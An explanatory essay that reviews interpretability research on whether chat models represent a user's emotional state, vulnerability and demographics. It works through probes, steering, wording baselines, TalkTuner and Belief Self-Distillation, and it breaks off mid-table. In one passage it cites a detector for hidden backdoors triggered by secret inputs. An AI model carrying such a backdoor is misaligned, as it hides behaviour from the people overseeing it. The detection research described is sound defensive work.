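# Do Language Models Internally Represent a User's Emotional State and Vulnerability?

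## How probes read a language model, and what it means to represent a user

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer users' messages. A good answer often depends on who is asking, so a model may compute information about the user while producing its reply, such as their rough age, how they feel and whether they are in trouble. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported evidence of such a "user model" for four demographic traits in an open chat model. Emotional state and vulnerability are harder to identify, but they matter more because people bring problems such as eviction and bereavement to chat assistants.

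Researchers look for a model's representation of its user with tools from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. The most common tool is the probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input and guesses some property. A probe is simple enough to work through by hand, but it is harder to say what its success shows, and much of the dispute over whether models "represent" their users is about that question.

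Suppose a user writes, "My landlord evicted me this morning. I have $640 until payday. Can you help me make a budget?" The message contains no word for a feeling, but most human readers would suspect distress, meaning suffering or strain. They would also see vulnerability, meaning a raised susceptibility to harm. Vulnerability need not involve any feeling, since someone with nowhere to sleep is at risk even if they are calm.

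### From words to activations

The model splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "evicted" might become "ev" and "icted". It looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a table and passes it through a stack of layers. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, the model that Chen and colleagues examined, each vector has 5,120 numbers. Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token it reads or writes.

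A layer does two jobs. Its attention component moves information between positions, so that the vector at "me" can take up something from "landlord". A second component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither component replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the arithmetic of one layer, which comes to this if one leaves out a rescaling step:

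stream after the layer = stream before it + attention update + MLP update

After twenty layers, the stream holds the token's starting vector plus twenty updates of each kind. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless another update cancels it. In the first few layers, the vector at "evicted" holds little more than the word itself. In later layers, it can also hold information from earlier words, such as who lost the home. Attention in chat models can't draw on later tokens, so only the last token of the message can hold information from the whole message. Researchers therefore often probe there, or at the token just before the reply begins.

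Researchers also have to choose which layer to probe. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes the usual rule of thumb, that middle layers are richest in information because they sit between the layers that process the input and those that produce the output. Many researchers instead train a probe at every layer and keep the best one. With several dozen layers to choose from, a probe may come out best by chance, so researchers should test it again on data they didn't use to select it.

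### A probe in two dimensions

A linear probe computes p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number that shifts the result. To compute w·h, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), then converts the total, z = w·h + b, into a probability between 0 and 1.

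In a model whose residual stream has only two numbers, the last token of the eviction message might give h = (1.2, −0.5). A probe for distress with w = (2, 1) and b = −1 would then give a score of 2 × 1.2 + 1 × (−0.5) − 1 = 0.9. The sigmoid of 0.9 is about 0.71, so the probe's estimate is a chance of about 71 per cent that the message belongs with the "distressed" examples.

To train a probe, researchers collect messages labelled as distressed or not, record the model's activations, and use an optimiser to adjust the weights w and bias b until the probe makes few errors. With 5,120 weights and a thousand messages, a probe can fit almost any labelling, including a random one, so only its accuracy on messages outside the training set counts. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task with random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on that task, its success comes from its own flexibility.

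The weak point of probing is the labels used to train the probe. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that training a classifier requires the ground truth about the domain. This is easy to get for a board game, because the moves determine where every piece is. For distress, somebody has to supply the label, and the probe will learn to reproduce that person's judgement.

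A cruder method, which needs no optimiser, is to subtract the average activations for the ordinary messages from the average for the distressed ones. If the averages are (0.2, −0.3) and (1.0, 0.1), the difference is (0.8, 0.4). This mean-difference vector is a direction in activation space, and multiplying it into a message's activations, as with w, shows how far the message lies along that direction. It points the same way as w in this toy example, but the two can differ in a real model. The vector also reflects every other difference between the two sets of messages, including length and topic if the distressed messages happen to be longer or mostly about housing.

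Linear probing relies on an assumption that Barez and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that distance along the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Many concepts fit this hypothesis but some do not, so a linear probe's failure does not show that the information is missing.

Researchers can also use a direction to steer the model, by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs. Adding half of (0.8, 0.4) to the eviction message's activations gives (1.6, −0.3), and the probe's output rises from 0.71 to 0.87. That rise follows from the arithmetic, so evidence that the direction affects the model's behaviour has to come from the reply. For example, the model might ask whether the user has somewhere to stay tonight instead of producing a budget table. Chen and colleagues saw a similar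 effect when they steered their chatbot towards a user of low socioeconomic status. Before steering, it offered direct flights to Hawaii, and afterwards it said that none existed.

### Scoring a probe

To turn a probability into a yes or no, someone must pick a threshold. Suppose a test set has two distressed messages, which the probe scores at 0.71 and 0.40, and three ordinary ones, which it scores at 0.55, 0.20 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe catches one of the two distressed messages, a true positive rate of 50 per cent, and wrongly flags one of the three ordinary ones, a false positive rate of 33 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches both distressed messages at the same false positive rate. Raising it to 0.6 removes the false positive, but the probe still misses the distressed message it scored at 0.40.

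AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a probe's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores above a randomly chosen non-case. The five messages make six pairs of one distressed and one non-distressed message, and the distressed message scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. None of these figures depends on how common distress is among the messages a deployed model receives, so they give only limited information about how an alarm would perform in daily use.

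### Whose emotion, and where

"The user's emotion" can mean at least four things, and a probe trained on one can easily be mistaken for a probe of another.

The emotion a text expresses can differ from the emotion its writer feels. The eviction message expresses almost no emotion, but the user could be frightened, numb, or even relieved to be out of a bad flat, and the three sentences don't give enough information to tell. If the user had written "lol evicted, what a great day", the text would have expressed cheer on its surface and probably meant the reverse. The model's inference about the user's state is distinct from both the expressed emotion and the actual one. It is whatever the model's activations encode as a guess from the words and the circumstances. Separately, some emotion concept, perhaps warmth, shapes how the model's reply will sound.

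Even human readers often misidentify the emotions that writers say their own posts express. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues had 123 social media users submit 729 of their own posts and label the emotions in them, choosing from 27 emotions plus "neutral". Strangers and five language models then labelled the same posts. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines the share of a reader's labels that were right with the share of the writer's labels that the reader found. A perfect score is 1. The models averaged 0.40. People of the writer's own age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and people who differed on at least two of those scored 0.28. For sadness and grief, though, the demographically similar readers did about as well as the models or better.

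The scores probably make reading emotions look harder than it now is, because the list of emotions is so detailed that near misses count as errors, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. But the scores may also understate how hard it is to read a writer's actual state. Writers marked the emotions they believed their posts *expressed*, which may differ from what they felt as they typed, and readers disagreed with them this much about expressed emotion alone. A probe trained on readers' labels therefore learns readers' impressions of a post, which may not match what the writer felt.

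The model's inference about the user's emotion is also hard to separate from the emotion that shapes its reply because both appear in the same activations, a few tokens apart. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found that the emotion concepts active at the end of a user's message often differ from those active just before the reply. When a cheerful user reported having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, activation along the model's "terrified" direction rose while the model was still processing the message, even though the user was not terrified. The activation fits the danger of the situation better than any feeling the user has, and a "desperate" activation on the eviction message could likewise reflect the situation rather than the user's feelings.

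A probe may detect distress without identifying who is distressed. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes probing for a concept from probing for a proposition, and describes work on how models bind concepts together, so that "Greg" and "Italy" become "Greg lives in Italy". If the user had instead written "My sister's landlord evicted her this morning", a probe for distress might respond just as strongly. Only a probe that told the two messages apart would support the claim that *this user* is distressed.

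### Three strengths of "represents"

The word "represents" is also ambiguous. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, it is not obvious what can be inferred from a successful probe. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort how scientists and philosophers use the word into three levels, according to whether the information in an internal state is merely present, in a usable form, or actually used. A slightly different division is more practical for claims about users.

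The weakest claim is that a property can be *decoded* from the activations. The evidence is a probe that does better than chance on new messages and better than its random-label control. This is a low bar, met even by the loosest sense of representation that Baker and colleagues describe, in which a person's heart rate represents their excitement. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows mathematically why. A model computes its activations from the text, and computation cannot add information about the property, so the activations can never contain more of it than the text did. Under a mild assumption, they contain exactly as much. The activations then contain anything a reader could in principle work out from the eviction message, whether or not the model has inferred it. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that neuroscientists call this problem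 "decoding from the retina", because a powerful enough decoder can recover objects from the signals in the eye even though the eye does not recognise objects.

Many researchers respond by allowing only simple probes, on the theory that if a weighted sum can pick out a property, later layers could use it too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that measuring information requires the best probe available. Simple probes are better for studying what the model has worked out, but they don't settle the question, because they may only be detecting a word such as "evicted", which is already a linear signal at the first layer.

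Hence the middle claim, that the property can be decoded *beyond what the wording gives away*. The evidence is a comparison with a wording baseline: a classifier that sees only surface features of the text, such as which words and short phrases occur, and never touches the language model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this baseline the floor, calls the best score possible from the full input the ceiling, and measures how much of the gap a probe covers:

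share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe with an accuracy of 0.90 closes half the gap between a floor of 0.80 and a ceiling of 1, but shows no gain if the floor is 0.90. *Conditional probing* (2021) uses a related method that measures what the activations add to a baseline the probe already has.

Garg's reanalysis of older work on whether models represent truth compared probes with a classifier that saw only the wording. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, the classifier scored 0.97 to 0.99, so a high probe score there was little evidence that the model represented truth. When the classifier was trained on those statements and tested on statements about Spanish–English translation, it fell to 0.49, about chance, while the published probes reached 0.97, which shows that their signal transferred and the wording cues did not. The same design would suit distress,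 with the probe and the classifier trained on messages about break-ins and lost jobs, then tested on messages about evictions, including some from landlords who ask how evictions work.

The strongest claim is that the model *uses* the information, and testing it requires intervening in the model's activations. One test removes the information by subtracting the part of h that lies along w. For h = (1.2, −0.5) and w = (2, 1), this leaves (0.44, −0.88), whose dot product with w is zero. The probe then gives every message the same output, 0.27, and the researcher checks whether the model's replies change. Another test, activation patching, copies the component along w from the eviction message into the model's run on a neutral one ("My landlord called me this morning") and checks whether the reply becomes gentler. The third test is steering.

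Barez and colleagues warn that if removing information from a model leaves its replies unchanged, the model may still have been using that information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Removal can also damage neighbouring concepts. Steering can trigger processing that no ordinary message would, and a direction that works on one kind of text may fail on another. A successful intervention shows that the direction can influence the reply, but not how the model normally produces it.

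A model can use information about distress even if the middle claim is false. For example, a model that softened its tone whenever the word "evicted" appeared would be using information fully available from the wording. Claiming that a model represents its user as distressed requires both kinds of evidence, as well as evidence that the representation links the distress to the user.

Philosophers disagree about whether activations must also be capable of *mis*representing a property to count as representing it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires this, along with the activations carrying information about the property and the system using that information for its task. For example, activations might register distress in a tenant who is actually relieved, leading the model to give a consoling reply. Harding includes the condition because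 errors are a large part of what we hope to explain. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. The condition seems worth keeping for a distress signal. Without it, a state that responds both to distress and to idle talk of eviction would count as an accurate record of "either distress or talk of eviction", so no false alarm would be an error.

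### The argument in six premises

Someone who proposes that developers read distress from a model's activations, and act on it, is committed to all of the following.

1. **The signal exists.** Activations carry information about emotional state beyond the wording baseline.
2. **It is about the user.** It does not merely reflect someone the user mentions, or the tone of the coming reply.
3. **It tracks distress.** It follows real suffering, including suffering that the text does not express, and does not simply respond to sad topics.
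4. **It is accurate enough at real base rates.** The base rate is how common real cases are among everything the detector sees. If they are rare, even a small false positive rate can mean that most flags are wrong.
5. **It leads to help.** The flag brings about a protective response, which could be a change of tone, a hotline number or a human contact, and the person is better off for it.
6. **The privacy cost is justified.** The benefit outweighs the harm of inferring, and perhaps storing, something that the user never chose to disclose.

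An alarm needs only decodable information, not the strongest sense of "represents". Barez and colleagues describe a mean-difference detector for hidden backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only after a secret trigger. The detector reached an AUROC above 99 per cent, with no evidence about whether the model used the direction that the detector measured. But if a classifier that sees only the wording does equally well, a developer could run that instead of reading the activations, so the first premise requires more than decodability.

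Whether the model uses the representation matters for later premises. If a model's replies already depend on its estimate that the evicted user is distressed, that estimate affects the user even if nobody has built an alarm, and the user can't see it. The fifth premise needs evidence that no probe can provide, because a model could represent the user's distress perfectly and still reply with only a budget for $640.

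## Can probes read who the user is, or only how the user writes?

The first premise is that activations carry more information about a user than the wording reveals. The evidence for it starts with demographic traits, which are easier to label than feelings because people can report facts such as their age. Chen and colleagues published the founding study in 2024. A reanalysis from October 2026 has undercut its best-known result, the near-perfect accuracy of its probes.

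### TalkTuner

Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner, a dashboard beside a chat window that shows the chatbot's current estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. To train the probes, they needed conversations labelled with those traits. No suitable collection from real users existed, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations, with each model playing both user and assistant. The instruction for a male user included the line "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender."

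As a check on the assigned labels, GPT-4 classified the users' traits from the conversations. Its answers matched the labels in 88 per cent of the conversations for age, 93 per cent for gender and 95 per cent for socioeconomic status. For education, GPT-4 could not reach a firm answer unless the user stated their education level outright.

The researchers then trained two kinds of probe on Llama-2-Chat-13B. For the *reading probes*, they appended the words "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on) to the conversation and probed the last token. The best of these had an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.98 on conversations held back from training. For the *control probes*, they appended nothing and probed the last token of the user's own message, and accuracy was 0.91 to 0.96. The appended words in effect prompt the model to infer the trait, so only the control probes measure what information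 is present when the model is about to answer an ordinary request. An alarm that ran during normal use would have to rely on that same information.

Accuracy rose from layer to layer, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes picked up more than the raw text. This is weak evidence, because the last appended token carries very little information from the conversation in the first layers. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even if later layers only collected telltale words.

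The steering tests are stronger evidence. For each trait, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two replies to each question, steering one towards, say, an older adult and the other towards an adolescent. They steered by adding a control probe's weight vector, multiplied by eight, to the activations in layers 20 to 29 until the reply was complete. GPT-4 then had to match the replies to the users. It succeeded on all 30 questions for both age and education, 29 for socioeconomic status and 28 for gender, compared with about 15 expected from guessing. Moving the activations the same distance along the reading probes' directions worked less well, with 24 to 28 successes, even though the reading probes were more accurate. This is probably because their directions push activations outside the range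 the model normally produces.

When the researchers steered the chatbot towards a user with little schooling, it called DNA "a special book" of instructions. Steering towards a high-status user made it recommend more expensive cars and New York apartments, and stronger steering raised the prices further.

Nineteen people, mostly students or researchers, then used TalkTuner to plan a trip, a party outfit and an exercise routine. Eight were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them or that it was so accurate. Five found it uncomfortable to watch, and seven worried about privacy. The group still strongly wanted to see the estimates, with an average rating of 6.1 out of 7. Nearly half of the participants used the controls to uncover biased replies. One had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set his status to low. A woman who got better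 answers after setting her gender to male said this made her sad.

After six turns, the dashboard matched participants' own reports of their age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time. All 19 participants had at least a college degree, at least 17 were in the "adult" bracket and 11 were women, so a dashboard that displayed "adult, college, female" for everyone would have been right at least 47 times out of 57, or 82 per cent. The comparison is rough because not every conversation lasted six turns, but it suggests that the 78 per cent figure is little evidence that the probes were reading these users.

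The mistakes are more informative. One woman asked for camping ideas and another mentioned that she owned no dresses, and the dashboard showed both as men with some schooling. It also showed a man as female, and the chatbot recommended dresses to him. Several times, Chen and colleagues saw the probe misidentify a user but match how the chatbot was treating them, so a user model can be useful to read even when it is inaccurate.

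### How far word counts get

Garg tested how much of the probes' accuracy the wording alone could explain. The baseline was a classifier that counts words, word pairs and runs of two to four characters, and weights each by how distinctive it is. The table lists its accuracy beside that of the published probes.

| Trait | Wording baseline (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | Baseline trained on GPT-3.5's conversations, tested on Llama's |
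|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe falls within the baseline's interval. Every control probe falls below the baseline's central estimate, but the control probes for gender and socioeconomic status are still within the interval.

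Garg calls the gap between floor and ceiling the *headroom*, and writes U for the share of it that a probe recovers. Gender is the most favourable case for the probes. With the ceiling set at 1, the reading probe gives

U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25

or 0.27 before rounding. On the 480 gender conversations that Chen and colleagues held back, this advantage amounts to about ten conversations. It is also unstable. If the true floor were 0.89, the bottom of its interval, U would be 0.45, and if it were 0.94, U would be zero. With so little headroom, the raw scores are a better guide than U, and they show no clear gain over counting words.

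A classifier using word counts recovered the age label 98 per cent of the time, while GPT-4 agreed with the label only 88 per cent of the time. The classifier probably did better because it trained on thousands of labelled examples and could learn how GPT-3.5 writes an adolescent differently from a child, whereas GPT-4 had to judge from general knowledge. The contrast was sharper for education, which GPT-4 often could not determine at all, while the classifier reached 0.97. The probes trained on the same labels and could exploit the same habits in GPT-3.5's writing.

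Garg's last column supports this reading. When the baseline was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's, its accuracy dropped by 6 to 16 points, so part of what it had learned was one model's style of role-play. The natural next step is to test the probes the same way. If a gender probe still scored 0.94 where the baseline fell to 0.76, it would close 75 per cent of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy, which would be real evidence of a user model.

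Garg points out that these results don't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a representation of the user. The role-players deliberately wrote the trait into the conversation, so a model that represents its users very well could produce the same probe scores as one that doesn't represent them at all. To settle the question, researchers need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the trait.

*What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to TalkTuner, tested gender probes trained only on synthetic conversations on comments by Reddit users who had reported their gender. The probes were 89.5 per cent accurate. This is better evidence than the original accuracies, because nobody told the Reddit users to make their gender show. But men and women on Reddit may also discuss different things, so the figure can't support the first premise until it is compared with how well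 gender can be predicted from the wording of the same comments alone. It is even less certain that the probes would work on chatbot conversations, because *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) found that probes trained on planted cues fail on the beliefs that models form in natural conversations.

### The limit set by the text

Even a better probe cannot extract more information about the user from a model's activations than the text contains. Suppose two tenants send identical eviction messages, but one is frightened and the other is relieved. The model computes the same activations for both, so a probe gives both the same score. If 70 of every 100 people who send that message are frightened, no probe, at any layer of any model, can be right about more than 70 of the 100.

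Information theorists call this limit the data-processing inequality and write it as

I(user; activations) ≤ I(user; text)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. "Text" has to cover everything the model receives, including earlier messages and any stored notes about the user. A model with a long history to draw on may be able to separate the two tenants, but only because the history does.

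A probe can still show that the model has inferred something, because the model learned in training what a text implies, while a word counter has to learn everything from the labelled examples. In Garg's reanalysis of place names, a classifier that sees only the spelling of a name predicted where in the world the place is with an R² of 0.61, meaning that it explained 61 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. Probes on two sizes of Llama-2 reached 0.88 and 0.91. The spelling does not state the location, so the difference is largely due to geography that the models had learned. For places within New York City, spelling alone reached 0.33 and the probes 0.22 and 0.36, which is no evidence that the models had learned a map of the city.

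The equivalent for distress would be a model that connects an eviction and $640 until payday with fear or hardship, even when a word counter has never seen that combination. There is some reason to expect that probes have more room to improve on word counts here than in the role-played demographics. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) ran word-count baselines for several concepts. They did very well on toxic messages and on attempts to break a model's safety rules, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98, but for sentiment, activations reached 0.97 and beat the word counts by 13 points. Sentiment is the closest of those concepts to emotion, but it is a property of the text, so the result concerns what a message expresses and leaves open what its writer feels.

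### What steering adds

A defender of TalkTuner can reply to Garg by pointing to the steering tests, in which shifting the activations along certain directions changed the chatbot's recommendations in ways that fit the intended user. Garg's floor measures only how well word counts predict a trait, and word counts can't change what the chatbot recommends, so the floor has no bearing on that result.

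Those directions may encode *the user is wealthy* or something looser, such as *wealth is relevant here*. Pushing the activations towards luxury would produce expensive cars in either case, and GPT-4 could match the replies to a rich user from the brands alone. A few observations suggest that the directions do represent the user. When the researchers used the control probe to steer towards upper-class status, the greeting changed to "Good day to you, sir/madam!", a change in how the chatbot addresses the user. The simplified account of DNA also suits a particular listener and is unrelated to the topic of schooling. A sharper test would compare the user-wealth direction with one for the wealth of a third person, such as the user's employer, and check whether only the first changes how the chatbot speaks to the user.

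In their 2025 follow-up, Chen and colleagues repeated the work on several open models and framed it as causal mediation analysis, which tests whether a cause produces its effect through an intermediate step. Here the cause is a cue in the user's message, the intermediate step is the model's internal estimate of the user, and the effect is the reply. The researchers measured the link from cue to estimate by deleting single words from the input and recording how much the probe's prediction changed. They measured the link from estimate to reply by steering the estimate on 120 user requests. Steering had the same effect on the replies as telling the model who the user was.

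That equivalence is the best evidence so far that the directions concern the user, because a stated trait is clearly about the person asking. But it doesn't show that cues affect the reply only through the model's estimate of the trait. Even if cues change the estimate, and a large artificial change in the estimate changes the reply, most of a cue's influence in ordinary conversation could still bypass the estimate. To measure the share that passes through it, researchers would have to leave the cue in place, hold the estimate at the value it had without the cue, and see how much of the change in the reply disappears.

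*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced the model's ordinary computation instead of making large artificial changes to it. The model had to fill in the gender field of a Wikipedia-style infobox for a synthetic user who liked the gym and heavy weights. Some individual neurons both distinguished the genders, with AUROCs above 0.8, and contributed to the answer. So a model can infer gender from preferences and use the inference, at least when the task requires it.

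### Changing one feature at a time

Experiments in 2026 on Llama-3.2-3B, a model about a quarter of the size of the one in TalkTuner, tested whether and how individual features of a message affect probes' estimates of the user. They used minimal pairs, which are two messages that differ in a single respect. The experimenter made one kind of edit at a time to 48 neutral messages on topics such as travel, cooking and money, producing 520 pairs. The edits included adding an emoji, using slang, complicating the grammar, mentioning a price range and stating a feeling. Probes modelled on Chen and colleagues' estimated the user's age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood from the messages before and after each edit.

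Adding an emoji had the largest effect on predicted gender. It moved the probe's score by an average of 0.62 before conversion to a probability, compared with 0.035 for a random edit. It changed the prediction in 15 per cent of the relevant pairs, always from male to female. More complex grammar raised the education estimate, and typos or missing punctuation lowered it. Phrases such as "five-star" changed the predicted status in 6 of 10 pairs, compared with 1 of 16 for phrases such as "cheapest". Switching between American and British spelling had almost no effect.

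The gender probe also leaned strongly male by default, giving a neutral message a score of 2.75, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.94 that the user is male. "As a dad of three" raised the score by 2.75 to 5.5 (0.996), and "as a mum of three" lowered it by the same amount to 0 (0.5). The mother ended up at an even chance only because the neutral score was so high, so anyone who reads such a number as the model's estimate of one user's gender needs to know the neutral score too. "My husband and I" scored slightly more male than "My wife and I" (0.97 against 0.95). With single phrases and so small a gap, this may be chance, but it would also be expected if the probe responded partly to any mention of a man.

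Mood is the trait that matters most for detecting distress, and its probe behaved differently from the others. Its predictions changed most when users said how they felt. Slang also shifted them considerably, and adding a single emoji changed the predicted mood in half of the pairs. A separate check tested whether the probes were reading the user's own attributes. The four demographic probes were, but the mood probe only partly distinguished the user's emotion from the overall emotional tone of the conversation.

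Both findings count against reusing such a probe as an alarm. The eviction message has no emoji, slang or word for a feeling, which are the features that moved the mood probe most. The probe might still respond to the eviction itself, but none of the edits tested this by replacing an ordinary event with a painful one. A smiling emoji at the end of a desperate message, added out of politeness or habit, might well push the estimate the wrong way.

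The pattern held across models. With new probes for Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the ranking of which edits moved which traits correlated with the original ranking at 0.88 to 0.92. Different models may form similar impressions of people, but the similarity could also come from the conversations used to train the probes. If the women in those conversations use more emojis than the men, probes on every model will learn to treat an emoji as a sign that the user is a woman.

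One demonstration came close to the missing mediation test. A user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight, and the probe classified the user as male with a score of 0.88. Adding one emoji changed the classification to female, with a score of 0.90, and the reply focused more on anxiety and reassurance. When the experimenter kept the emoji but steered the estimate back towards male, the reassurance disappeared. But the steering pushed the male score to 0.998, above the original 0.88, so it may have suppressed the reassurance by itself rather than by cancelling the emoji's effect. Restoring the score to exactly its original value, across many messages, would distinguish these explanations.

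### When the user changes

A representation of the user should also change when the user does. Another set of experiments on Llama-3.2-3B tested this for age. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 48 conversations in which the first two messages came from a person in one age group and the next three from someone in another. In one version the switch was announced, for example by a child saying that his mother was taking over the computer. In the other it was unannounced, for example when a child's questions about a pirate teddy bear were followed by a request for a memo on project deadlines. An age probe at layer 20 of 28 detected announced switches almost immediately, but took up to two turns on average to detect unannounced ones, depending on the new age group.

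The result could mean that the model updates its representation of who is typing. It could equally mean that the probe gives the most weight to recent words, since a memo about deadlines sounds adult whatever came before it. Testing messages whose wording suggests a different age from the user's, such as a parent's request for a bedtime story about the pirate bear, would help distinguish the two explanations. Models do seem to retain traits that users state outright. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that when an introduction gave the user's age group, that group was still the models' top prediction at the end of about 90 per cent of conversations.

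The experimenter also asked Llama-3.2-3B directly which age group the user belonged to. It overwhelmingly answered "child", regardless of the user's age group, even though the probes read the age groups from its activations with high accuracy. Asking for a code word for each group did not help much. Steering the model towards the correct age group improved its answers, and steering away from it made them worse. This suggests that the direction has some connection to what the model treats as age, but that the model made little use of it without steering.

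## What models infer about users in natural conversations, and whether they act on it

A model's reply depends on what the model infers about the user, which may be wrong. A probe trained on factual labels for users, such as "female" or "frightened", can miss the model's inference when it differs from the label.

Choi, Huang and colleagues at the AI research lab Transluce measured this gap in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025). They used PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose users had reported their gender in a survey. To find out which gender Llama-3.1-8B assumed, they added a request to the end of each conversation, such as one for a made-up Wikipedia infobox about the user, and had another model classify the gender in the answer. They call the assumption shown in these answers the model's *revealed belief*.

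They also built a decoder, a copy of the model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations in words. Its answers matched users' reported gender 61 per cent of the time and the model's revealed belief 73 per cent. It predicted revealed beliefs better than a linear probe trained on users' reported genders, the usual kind of training label. The researchers kept only conversations in which two different requests revealed the same gender, so the comparison excludes the cases where the model's assumption was least stable.

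### Belief Self-Distillation

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (September 2026) describes a method that needs no facts about users, because it trains on the model's own answers. The paper calls these answers "beliefs", meaning only the probabilities that a model gives to different descriptions of its user.

For the eviction conversation, the researchers would show the model the whole exchange, ask a question such as "Which best describes this user's apparent emotional baseline?" with lettered options, and record the probability of each letter. Because models tend to favour some letters, the researchers repeat the question in different wordings and rotate the options. They use six versions for emotional state, so that every option appears in every position once. The average across versions might be neutral 0.6, stressed 0.3 and sad 0.1.

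Next, they run the model on the conversation alone, without the question, and take the activations at the last token in one layer. A matrix A compresses these 4,096 numbers to 128. A second copy of the model then gets the question without the conversation. Another matrix, B, expands the 128 numbers back to 4,096 and adds them to the copy's activations:

copy's new activations = copy's own activations + B × (A × activations from the conversation)

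The copy answers the question, and the loss measures how far its answers are from the original ones. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which multiplies each original probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the copy's probability and adds up the results. If the copy answers neutral 0.3, stressed 0.6 and sad 0.1, then

loss = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.21

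The loss is zero when the two sets of answers agree. Training adjusts A and B but leaves the model unchanged. The copy never sees the conversation, so all its information about this user has to come from the 128 numbers.

The researchers did this for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using about 58,000 texts and 13 attributes. Five attributes are social traits (gender, continent, education, politics and income), and eight concern the interaction, including the user's intent, trust in AI and perceived emotional state. Less than half of the texts, about 27,000, are real conversations from a public collection called WildChat. The other 31,000 are adversarial prompts, which the researchers added because hostile users are rare in ordinary chat.

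### Reading and changing the beliefs

The researchers read a belief by training linear probes on the 128 numbers to predict the model's most probable answer. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which averages F1 over an attribute's possible values so that rare values count as much as common ones. The compression loses little, since these probes scored 0.66 to 0.68, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for probes on the full activations and 0.32 for probes on random vectors.

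These scores measure agreement with the model's answers, so a probe that accurately reads the model's mistaken belief counts as correct. But random vectors are a weak baseline, and the scores can't support the first premise without a wording baseline.

The researchers steered the model with mean-difference vectors to change a belief, for example from "male" to "female". They did this with both the 128-number vectors, written in through B, and ordinary activations, and counted how many of the model's multiple-choice answers flipped.

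| Model | 128-number vector | Ordinary steering | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because B was trained to change the answers to these questions and ordinary steering wasn't. When the researchers replaced B with a random matrix, steering got worse for 85 of the 86 pairs of values in Llama, 71 in OLMo and 62 in Qwen. This shows that B had learned where to change the model's internal state, but it doesn't show how much the changed belief matters outside these questions. For ordinary replies, the paper gives examples, such as a model suggesting cheaper travel when it believes the user's income is lower.

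Steering one attribute in Llama also flipped an average of 37 per cent of the answers about the 12 others. Some of this is reasonable, since a hostile user is more likely to have bad intentions. In all three models, the directions for hostility, bad intent, distrust of AI and low tolerance for errors were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (identical directions score 1). The model's belief about a user's intent also affects how often it refuses harmful requests. Overlap between attributes would be a problem for a distress signal if a user who merely seemed poor registered as stressed, or if a desperate user who swore at the chatbot registered as hostile.

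### Stated cues and natural conversation

Belief Self-Distillation also tested probes trained on plainer cues than those in TalkTuner's role-played conversations. The training prompts put a statement about the user before an everyday task, such as "Hi! I don't have much money" before a request to explain why people must file tax returns. The paper then tested the probes on new tasks with such statements and on the natural collection, where guessing would score about 0.34.

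| Training data for the probe | Macro-F1 on stated cues | Macro-F1 on the natural collection |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
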